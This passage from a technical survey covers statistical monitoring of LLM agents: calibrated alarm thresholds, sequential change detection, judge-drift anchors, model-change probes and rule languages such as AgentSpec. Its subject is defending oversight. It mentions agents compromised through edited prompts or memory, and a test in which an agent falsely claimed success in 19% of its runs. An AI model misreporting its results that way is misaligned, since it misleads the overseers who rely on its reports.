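where $p_0$ is the reference rate of suspicious steps and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = \log 6$, the factors are again 4 and 2/3. Since the true rate is unknown, the method learns both $p_0$ and the definition of a suspicious step from labelled runs. The result is a readable list of conditions joined by "and" and "or".

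Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as it fixed bugs. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens and stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. "Output precision", apparently the share of finished runs that solved the task, rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. If that reading is right, about nine in ten alarms were correct, because about four in five runs would have failed without the monitor.

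### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues released E-valuator in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It turns the scores of any verifier into an alarm. The scores $S_1, \ldots, S_t$ follow one distribution in runs that end in success and another in runs that end in failure. The method bets with the ratio of the two:

$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1, \ldots, S_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(S_1, \ldots, S_t \mid \text{success})}.$$

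When computed with the true distributions, $M_t$ is an e-process, and its logarithm grows faster on average in failing runs than the logarithm of any other e-process. The scores within a run need not be independent, because $M_t$ uses the whole history.

The two distributions are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. For each step number, they train a logistic regression classifier to predict success from the scores so far. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction into a ratio. Suppose 60% of all runs succeed and, after three scores, the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6, so $M_3 = 6$.

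An estimated ratio isn't exactly a fair bet, so an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$ can produce a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$. A variant of this rule that randomly lowers the threshold on the last step exceeded the permitted rate on four of the paper's six datasets.

E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using the successful runs from a reserved half of the calibration runs. As with Dubey's monitor, the threshold depends on the highest value each of these runs reached, so it accounts for repeated checks during a run. The procedure works for any score, including a CUSUM or the verifier's raw output.

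### How many calibration runs

The threshold comes with two numbers: $\alpha$, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and $\delta$, the probability that the actual rate exceeds $\alpha$ because the operator drew an unrepresentative calibration set.

Let $q$ be the value that a share $\alpha$ of all healthy runs exceeds. A threshold at or above $q$ keeps the false-alarm rate within $\alpha$. The operator doesn't know $q$, and the highest threshold that $n$ calibration runs can supply is their largest maximum. This is too low if all $n$ runs stayed below $q$, which happens with a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. The probability has to be no greater than $\delta$, so

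$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

E-valuator needs at least 59 successful runs for $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ and 459 for $\alpha = \delta = 0.01$. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that such minimum sample sizes predate language-model monitoring and come from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one type of error while minimising the other.

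If 60% of runs succeed and half of them go to the classifiers, the operator needs about 200 labelled runs in total to have 59 successful ones for the threshold. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split a total limit of 5% into $\alpha = 0.045$ and $\delta = 0.005$, which requires 116 successful runs for the threshold. With failures as rare as those at the start of this section, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.054%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 successful runs.

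These minimum numbers give a poor detector. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest value in the calibration set, so one unusual healthy run can set it too high to detect most failures. On a dataset of 5,000 mathematics problems, Sadhuka and colleagues found that the number of calibration runs had little effect on the average results, but the results varied more between repetitions with only 100 labelled runs.

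### Results on HotpotQA

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent used search tools to answer them, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the probability of success after each call. The permitted false-alarm rate in this comparison was 40%.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 84% | 41% |
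| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Calibrated single threshold on the score | 36% | 12% |

The last row isn't a direct comparison with E-valuator, because the single threshold used less than a third of its false-alarm allowance. But an operator could choose at random between the thresholds in the first and last rows, in proportions that produce 31% false alarms. This would catch about 55% of the failures, well below E-valuator's 78%, so the sequence of scores contains information that a single threshold misses.

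The single threshold may have left so much of its allowance unused because the verifier writes its estimate as text and probably favours round numbers. If many healthy runs share the same worst score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they reduced PrefixGuard to a few states. Of 48 monitors calibrated for 10% false alarms, 25 raised no alarms on any test run, because too many successful runs had reached the state with the highest risk.

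A limit of 40% is far too loose for an agent that rarely fails. It makes more sense for saving computation on a task that the agent often gets wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the mathematics problems. E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens by ending some runs early, but accuracy fell to 49%.

### The case for a single threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from July 2026, question whether the estimated ratios are worth the trouble. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one fixed threshold. They choose it in two ways. The stricter method limits the false-alarm rate with high confidence, as E-valuator does. The other, conformal risk control, limits it only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. It chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

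$$\frac{\text{false alarms in calibration} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of successful calibration runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robots, uses the same kind of threshold and explains why it works. If the new run is healthy and comparable to the calibration runs, its worst score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ worst scores. With 19 calibration runs and a threshold at the most extreme of them, a new healthy run goes beyond it with a probability of 1 in 20.

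Conformal risk control therefore needs only 19 successful runs for a 5% limit, instead of 59. Dubey's minimum of 15 healthy runs is slightly too small even for this, since the lowest average rate it can guarantee is 1/16, or 6.25%. The next table shows how many calibration runs may trigger an alarm when the limit is 5%. The last column uses E-valuator's exact calculation with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Successful calibration runs | Limit on average | Limit with 95% confidence |
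|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | not possible |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 4 |
| 500 | 24 | 16 |

A single team's true false-alarm rate can differ greatly from the average. If many teams each calibrated on 19 runs, about 38% would have a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and 14% would have one above 10%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows similar variation in a related problem, deciding when a language model should decline to answer. Across 5,000 divisions of the same data into calibration and test sets, the wrong-answer rates exceeded both of their targets in 37% of cases. A team that calibrates once should therefore prefer the high-confidence method if it has enough runs.

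Schirmer and colleagues compared both methods with E-valuator on the steps of mathematical solutions, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful responses. On the mathematics problems, the single threshold with a high-confidence limit caught about as many failures as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold, and conformal risk control caught more than the high-confidence version. Both single thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The version of E-valuator that uses $1/\alpha$ directly as its threshold caught the most failures when the permitted false-alarm rate was low, but with one of the two models it exceeded the permitted rate at 5% and 10%.

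### Why the two papers disagree

The single threshold with a high-confidence limit is almost the same monitor as the one that did poorly on HotpotQA, so the calibration method can't explain much of the disagreement. Differences between the verifiers are a more likely cause.

On HotpotQA, the verifier was a prompted general-purpose model with an AUROC of 0.654. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to judge the steps of a solution. With this verifier and a false-alarm limit of about 30%, all the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral 7B. Combining several scores helps when each one is noisy, but it adds little when the verifier gives a wrong step a clearly low score, because that one score is enough. The results on the two datasets of harmful text fit this explanation. The single thresholds caught the most where the verifier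 had been trained for exactly this task, and E-valuator caught the most where it had not.

Schirmer and colleagues then replaced the mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral gave its own words, which required no extra computation. At the same limit, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% for every monitor, so changing the score affected detection far more than changing the alarm rule.

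The tasks differ as well. Sadhuka and colleagues tested two agents that call tools, while Schirmer and colleagues tested none. Both papers use mathematics problems from the same collection, but with different models and verifiers.

The claim about speed also depends on how delay is measured. Schirmer and colleagues average the alarm time over correctly flagged runs only. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps needed to flag a failing run, but don't say how they count failing runs that the monitor never flags. On their mathematics problems, E-valuator needed 5.5 steps at a limit of 30%, and every other monitor needed at least 6.8.

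In an invented example, ten failing runs last ten steps each. Monitor A catches four of them, all at step 5. Monitor B catches the same four at step 5 and four more at step 9.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average over caught runs | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| Average if missed runs count as 10 steps | 8 steps | 7.6 steps |

B is never later than A on any run, but it looks slower if one counts only the runs it caught. Schirmer and colleagues observed that the E-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions but caught them later. At least part of that delay could come from the additional, harder cases. A fairer comparison would show the share of all failing runs that each monitor had caught by each step.

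### A test on desktop tasks

CURA deals with agents closer to the ones this kind of monitor is meant for. It uses a CUSUM to add up six signals per step, including the number of tokens, how far the screen differs from a prediction, and phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning. It sets the threshold using only successful runs. Kumar and colleagues start with a very high threshold and lower it by a fixed amount each time, checking whether the calibration runs still support the claim that the false-alarm rate is below the limit. They keep the last threshold that passes.

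To test the guarantee, they divided the 290 successful runs 200 times into sets for fitting, calibration and testing. The method allows the false-alarm rate to exceed the chosen limit in up to 5% of divisions. On the test sets, the rate exceeded a 5% limit in 2.0% of divisions, a 10% limit in 4.5% and a 20% limit in 6.5%. All the divisions reuse runs of one agent on one benchmark, so the results show that the calculation works but not that the guarantee will hold for other agents or benchmarks.

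At a limit of 10%, the CUSUM caught 41% of the failures in this test. Token-count and step-count alarms, which are much simpler but use the same kind of calibration, each caught 34%. At a limit of 5%, the token-count alarm caught slightly more failures than CURA (27% against 24%). Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting version with an alarm at $1/\alpha$. At a limit of 10%, it flagged 9.7% of the healthy runs. It caught fewer failures than the CUSUM but fired earlier.

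### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that future healthy runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that if someone shuffled a new healthy run in among the old ones, no one could tell from the statistics which run was new. Chen and colleagues point out that exchangeability allows runs to depend on one another but rules out any systematic change between past and future runs of the same class.

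The condition also applies to the tasks. If the 59 calibration runs cover only six tasks, the formula for $n$ gives no guarantee for a run of a seventh task.

Someone also has to establish which calibration runs were healthy, and the agent's own reports are unreliable. In the CURA test, the agent claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of these claims (19%) were false. If an operator had accepted them all, the calibration set would have contained many failures with high scores. Even a detector that ranked every failure above every success would catch only about half of the failures if its threshold were set so that 10% of this set exceeded it. The monitor would raise too few alarms, but nobody would notice the mistake from the number of alarms.

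Even a valid limit holds only on average over all healthy runs. Suppose refunds make up 10% of the shop's healthy runs, and the monitor flags 41% of these and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, which meets the limit, but the staff who handle refunds would soon ignore the alarm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this by grouping tool calls by role and calibrating each group separately. Each group then needs its own minimum number of runs.

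None of these limits indicates how many failures a monitor will catch, since a monitor that never fires raises no false alarms. The same methods can limit missed failures instead if the operator calibrates on failed runs, but false alarms would then no longer be limited. If 10 in 10,000 runs fail, collecting 59 failed runs would take about 59,000 runs.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for agents that compares texts, using replies from two models, Luna and Sol. The chosen threshold raised no alarm on 192 legitimate replies from either model. For new replies that resembled these, the formula above would put the false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But when the test moved to legitimate requests with different wording and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. On Luna's replies, the stricter threshold had also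 reduced the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

The size of the change in healthy runs limits how far the false-alarm rate can rise. If no event becomes more than three percentage points more likely in healthy runs, a rate of 5% can rise to at most 8%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* found that violations grew with the measured change when thresholds stayed fixed. It recommends recalibrating once the change is large enough to push the old threshold over its limit. Replacing part of the agent can be enough to make this necessary. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

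## How can one tell that an agent has changed between runs?

In an earlier example, the shop's support agent went from giving store credit on 2 of every 100 refund tickets to 15, a change that can't be seen in any single run. A CUSUM designed for this change keeps a running total that it updates for every refund ticket, adding 2.01 if the ticket ends in a credit and subtracting 0.14 if it doesn't. After the change, the total rises by 0.18 per ticket on average, so it reaches a threshold of 6.9 after about 38 tickets. A shop with 100 refund tickets a day would get the alarm the same day.

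Operators can use the same method to monitor the success rate, the number of steps per run, the share of calls that go to each tool or the average score from an LLM judge. Finding the cause of an alarm is harder, and an operator who guesses wrong may roll back an agent that works properly or ignore a real fault.

### What can cause a shift

An agent's underlying model may change while its interface stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody detected the bugs for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

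The prompt or the tools may change instead. The same paper lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X. A compromised agent can look just like one with a new prompt, because an attacker who edits its instructions, memory or documents changes its behaviour in the same way a new prompt does.

An agent's success rate can change because its mix of tasks has changed, even if the agent has not. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of refund tickets and 60% of warranty claims. If warranty claims grow from 10% to 40% of the traffic, the overall success rate falls from 87% to 78%. Monitoring each type of task separately removes this effect and makes faults that are confined to one type easier to find. In *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality within one topic. A detector that pooled all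 topics never found the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that monitored each topic separately did.

Finally, the judge may change. An LLM judge is also a model behind an API, so its scores can fall even when the agent performs as well as before.

### Announced updates

When a provider announces a new model, the operator already knows the date of the change and does not need an alarm to detect it. The old baseline also no longer applies, since Dubey's monitor fell to chance level when he moved it from one model to another. The operator still needs to know whether the new version is worse, and can find out with an ordinary two-sample comparison. If the agent succeeded in 90% of 200 runs before the update and in 80% of 200 comparable runs after it, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 comparisons. A sequential detector would need more evidence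 because it has to allow for a change at any time.

If the new version passes the comparison, the operator collects a new baseline from it and restarts the detector. The comparison has to come first because otherwise a worse agent's runs would be treated as healthy in the new baseline, and the monitor would never report the decline.

### From a sequential test to a change detector

For unannounced changes, an e-process alone is a poor detector, because the gambler from the previous section is nearly broke after months of healthy runs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by letting a new gambler with \$1 join at every run. If $\Lambda_t^{(j)}$ is the money that the gambler who joined at run $j$ holds after run $t$, the detector adds up all of it:

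$$M_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Lambda_t^{(j)}.$$

When all gamblers place the same bet, with multiplier $L_t$ at run $t$, this reduces to $M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1)$. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic with a more general multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio.

The false-alarm bound for that statistic also applies here. Raising an alarm at $1/\alpha$ gives a mean time to false alarm of at least $1/\alpha$ runs, or at least 1,000 runs for a threshold of \$1,000. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth, instead of the sum, gives a version of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum if both versions use the threshold $1/\alpha$, because the sum is never smaller than the richest gambler's wealth and so never raises the alarm later.

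The multiplier only has to average at most 1 on healthy runs. Suppose a healthy agent scores at least 0.9 on average, where $x_t$ is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and something in between for a partial success. A suitable multiplier is

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda\,(0.9 - x_t).$$

With $\lambda = 5/3$, a failure multiplies the money by 2.5, a success by 0.83 and a score of 0.5 by 1.67. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even if the runs depend on one another, as long as the expected score of the next run given the past never drops below 0.9. If the success rate falls to 75%, the detector takes about 75 runs to reach \$1,000.

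Shin and colleagues demonstrate such a detector on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points and that the weak team of 2010–11 lost by at least one point on average. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector fired during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

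Even with a mean of 1,000 runs before a false alarm, about 63% of healthy deployments have one within the first 1,000 runs if false alarms come at a constant rate. One can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$ by giving the gamblers smaller starting sums that add up to at most \$1, but late changes then take longer to detect. If the gambler who joins at run $j$ brings $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars, the one who joins at run 1,000 starts with about a millionth of a dollar. In the example above, she needs about 150 more runs to make up for it. For a service that runs for years, the guarantee on the mean is therefore usually more practical.

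The operator must still say in advance which distributions count as healthy. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where both the old and the new distribution are unknown and belong to the same class.

### Betting on ranks

Vladimir Vovk and co-authors avoid a definition of "healthy" in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). Their method assumes only that the runs are exchangeable until something changes. Each run gets a score $a_i$ for how strange it is, for example its number of steps. The conformal p-value of the latest run is its rank among all runs so far,

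$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : a_i > a_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : a_i = a_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. As long as the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the agent starts to take more steps, small p-values become common. A gambler can bet on this with the multiplier $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which averages 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies her money by 5, and one of 0.5 by 0.71. Her money over time is called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that her money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ times its starting value is at most $\alpha$. If a new gambler joins at every run, the method becomes an e-detector, whose mean time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$.

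Evidence of a change fades if the test doesn't detect it quickly, because changed runs join the comparison group. After 100 old and 100 new runs, even if every new run is longer than every old one, the next new run's p-value averages 0.25, whereas the first new run's was almost zero. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the guarantee also requires the decision to stop to depend only on the p-values, so an operator who also reads the logs and stops when they look odd loses it. If an agent's tickets are harder on Mondays, its runs aren't exchangeable, and an alarm may reflect the harder tickets rather than a change in the agent.

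### A worse agent or a stricter judge?

To separate these causes, Li uses a fixed set of old items with human scores, called anchors. The current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the evidence that the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has changed. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move this gap. The operator can also easily measure the original judge's average gap, because they have the whole set.

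The experiments used 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 text summaries from TL;DR. Li drew streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and repeated each test 60 times. In one test, Li silently replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, Li gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter prompt. The table compares three detectors on the same anchor scores, with HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second in each cell.

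| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The z-test checks after every new score whether the recent average differs from the baseline at the 5% level, without correcting for the repeated checks. In the streams with a change, it fired too early in 16 of 60 cases on HelpSteer2 and in 10 of 60 on TL;DR. It fired after the change in all the others, so its alarms carried hardly any information. The e-process stayed well within its 10% limit on false alarms but was slow to detect the new model, with a median delay of about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

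A second e-process monitors the quality of the current items. If it fires, Li's rule waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the agent. If the anchor e-process has also fired by then, the rule attributes the change to the judge instead. With the stricter prompt and a wait of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and 5 of 120 TL;DR streams. With a wait of 300 items, the errors fell to 10 and 0. Having enough anchors matters just as much. When the judge scored only 50 different anchors, one after every 20 items, the rule attributed a simulated change in the judge to the agent in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams.

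The paper also reports that the new judge model never led to the agent being blamed. This was partly guaranteed, because the main detector responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. Half of the 120 streams above contained a real decline in quality, and the rule counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those. An operator who gets that verdict must therefore still recheck the agent with a trusted judge. Li calculated the baseline from one stored score per anchor. A live judge may score the same item differently each time, so an operator should have it score the anchors several times before monitoring starts.

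### Has the provider changed the model?

B3IT, a method by Chauvin and colleagues, tests the model directly, without using the agent's work. It looks for short prompts for which the model has two almost equally probable first words. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, but with these prompts, rounding and small variations in the computation can produce either word. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives only one of the two words.

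To find prompts whose answers vary, the method sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check collects three answers per prompt and measures how far their distribution has moved from the reference. A single prompt would be unreliable, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a quarter of checks, even if nothing has changed. All five prompts do this in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

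On nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, B3IT detected changes such as fine-tuning, pruning and added noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Hourly checks would cost \$2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that needs only the model's answers reached an AUROC of 0.61 at this cost and 0.88 at \$67 a year. B3IT's AUROC was 0.87 even after a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one, in which the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven are unconfirmed, so the study doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for real endpoints. The method also needs suitable prompts, which a search of 131 inexpensive endpoints found on at most 78%. An alarm shows that the model or the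 software and hardware that serve it have changed, but not whether the agent's work has suffered.

### Shifts in single agents and groups

To find which of many agents have changed, Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask every agent the same questions on several dates and repeat each question to average out random variation. They turn the answers into embeddings and use these to place each agent at each date as a point on a shared map, where agents with similar answers are close together. The test statistic for one agent is the distance it has moved between two dates. To estimate how far it would move by chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between the two dates and recalculates the distance. A test for groups needs fewer resources. It swaps the two dates for randomly chosen agents, keeping each agent's answers from the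 same date together.

One experiment looked for changes in 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a Ministral 8B model that could look up one real member's tweets. The model stayed the same, but the set of tweets it could see grew between 2018 and 2024. At 14 dates, the agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate), 25 times per question. For public health, the four clearest shifts fell in the two years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rank correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51 for public health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for candy (p = 0.956).

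The agents changed somewhat on all three topics, so a significant result for one agent would have meant little without the control questions. In simulations, the single-agent test flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents, compared with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. With 99 agents and 13 intervals, this would mean roughly 64 to 129 false positives per topic. A variant that splits the answers into separate samples comes close to the nominal rate but detects slightly fewer real changes. Bridgeford and Helm state that their method doesn't identify the cause of a shift. The simulated politicians answered isolated questions, so the results may not carry over to agents that use tools over many steps.

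### Letting a language model guess what has shifted

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler choose a new measure before each observation. A language model reads the stream so far, suggests what may have changed and turns this into yes-or-no questions. A simple classifier combines the answers into a score $f_t$. The bet wins if the next item scores higher than the average of $m$ stored items $Z_i$ from before the change:

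$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t).$$

The language model may change $f_t$ any number of times, because it must choose each $f_t$ before it receives $X_t$ and without access to the stored items.

In a stream of restaurant reviews, Zhou and colleagues raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, found the right question, and its detector was the fastest apart from one that knew the true difference in advance. Detectors based on embeddings were faster on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, where a known model update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change by showing that doctors less often had to restructure a note or delete unnecessary content, which matched what many of the doctors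 reported.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of stored items grows. In the experiments, 30 items were enough, but the features that Zhou and colleagues changed in the reviews and in a set of bird photographs were common, each appearing in at least 17% of items before the change. Rare actions need more stored runs. If a healthy agent gives store credit in 2% of runs, more than half of all sets of 30 runs contain no credit. With such a set and $\lambda = 0.5$, a bet on credits would gain 50% each time the healthy agent gave credit and lose nothing otherwise. A detector with a threshold of 1,000 would then raise a false alarm after a few hundred runs.

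### A nightly set of probe tasks

The shop could combine these ideas by testing its agent on the same tickets every night in a copy of the shop's systems. The copy is reset to the same state before each ticket, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier nights. A program checks the resulting database, so a changed judge can't affect the outcome. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often use as few as 10 to 50 test cases. The shop might write 40 tickets and run each ten times to measure the agent's success rate while it is healthy.

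If this rate is 92%, the detector can treat 90% as the lowest healthy value, which leaves room for measurement error. Each night, the shop draws 40 tickets at random, with repeats allowed, as Li does with anchors. Every draw then has the same expected success rate, even if some tickets are much harder. To average at least a year between false alarms, the shop sets the threshold at $365 \times 40 = 14{,}600$. With the multipliers of 2.5 and 0.83 from above, a drop to 75% would trigger an alarm after about 104 runs, or between two and three nights. Detecting a drop to 85% takes a smaller bet and about 20 nights. The shop can average detectors with different bets, because the average is also an e-detector.

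Besides the probe tasks, the shop would monitor its live runs, a few nearly tied prompts sent directly to the model, and the judge's scores on old human-labeled transcripts. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern.

| Live runs | Probe tasks | Direct prompts | Old transcripts | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | – | – | – | different users or tasks, a fault in a live tool, or an attack through live content |
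| alarm | alarm | alarm | – | a different model |
| alarm | alarm | – | – | a changed prompt, tool definition or agent program, possibly through tampering |
| alarm | – | – | alarm | a changed judge |
| – | – | alarm | – | a change in the model or its servers with no visible effect on the work yet |
| – | alarm | – | – | a fault in the test copy, or a decline on tasks that are rare in live traffic |

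If the agent and the judge use the same model, one update can set off all four alarms. The shop can tell a changed tool from a changed prompt by repeating the probe tasks with recorded tool results. The probe tasks won't reveal an attack hidden in a customer's message, because they contain no such message. Someone has to read the flagged live runs to tell such an attack from an ordinary change in the tickets.

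With several hundred live runs a day and only 40 probe runs a night, the live detector will often fire days before the probe detector has enough data. The shop should therefore limit risky actions such as credits at the first alarm, but wait several nights before naming a cause. It can shorten the wait by running extra probe tasks as soon as the live detector fires.

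## When is a simple rule enough?

A fixed check is a rule applied to the log, such as "no credit may exceed the price of the order". It needs no healthy runs to learn from and always gives the same result on the same log. But someone has to know in advance what can go wrong and describe it precisely enough for a program to test.

The table shows the result of applying each of seven such rules to the customer support run that ended in the $380.00 credit. We assume that only one rule is active at a time and that the monitor inspects each call before execution.

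| Kind of rule | Version for the shop | Support run |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | refund tickets may use any tool except issue_credit | blocks step 9 |
| Cap on steps | at most 15 calls per ticket | no alarm |
| Cap on spending | no payment above the price of the order | blocks step 9 |
| Repeated-call counter | at most two identical calls in a row | blocks step 8 |
| Required step | after a failed refund, get_order before any payment | blocks step 7 |
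| Result format | get_order must return an item, a price and a delivery date | no alarm |
| Recomputed total | the amount paid must equal the sum of the returned items | blocks step 9 |

The required-step rule triggers earliest because it covers the agent's first mistake, the unchecked retry. The spending cap would stop the $380.00 credit but allow a $38.00 credit, so the shop might still pay the customer twice. The format check raises no alert because every result has the right form. It would catch an empty page from get_order, but not a price of $83.00 instead of $38.00.

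Some of these rules would also interrupt healthy runs. In the shop's 100 healthy runs, the agent gave store credit 12 times, and the allow-list would have blocked all 12. The agent also retried a refund directly six times, which breaks the required-step rule. Those retries happened to do no harm, but the shop may want to block them anyway. For the cap on steps, someone has to choose a number. The healthy runs averaged fewer than seven calls, so a cap of 15 leaves room for difficult tickets. An operator who derives the cap from healthy runs is in effect using the single calibrated threshold from the section on false alarms.

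### How a rule system intervenes

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. In this language, the shop's spending cap could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_credit
trigger issue_credit
check exceeds_order_price
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a call the agent is about to make, a change in its surroundings or the end of the task. The check consists of yes-or-no functions, and the rule takes effect only if all return true. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask a person for permission or run a different action. It can also tell the model which rule it was about to break, so the model can correct its plan.

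The rule is short because the difficult part is inside the check, exceeds_order_price. Someone still has to program it to find the right order in the log and read its price. Running the checks adds little time. They took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task.

In one test, a coding agent received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. In the paper's table, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The abstract reports over 90%, which fits the data if you leave out two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the intended fault. A reviewer let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

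The test with a household robot did include safe tasks. With the rules on, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions and completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, down from 58.6%. One rule, against pouring liquid onto objects that should stay dry, covered 96 dangerous scenarios.

Language models can write the rules too, but the rules tend to be too narrow or too broad. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the risky coding cases as examples, and its rules stopped 87% of the rest. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. The paper reports 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall for the robot's rules, but it also reports that they stopped 95.6% of dangerous cases. If the recall is correct, they missed 29%.

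### Combining several rules

Some rules depend on the history of a run and others on the content of a single call. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* combines both kinds for an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allows a repair only if someone approved it within the last six monitored steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also blocks reports that the application has marked as secret. A second monitor checks the text and destination of each outgoing report but keeps no history. The paper tests the monitors on seven scripted workflows with six unsafe calls and 28 safe ones.

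| Active monitors | Unsafe calls executed | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The workflows include violations designed for each monitor, so the test shows that the two monitors can work together but not how many of a real agent's mistakes they would catch.

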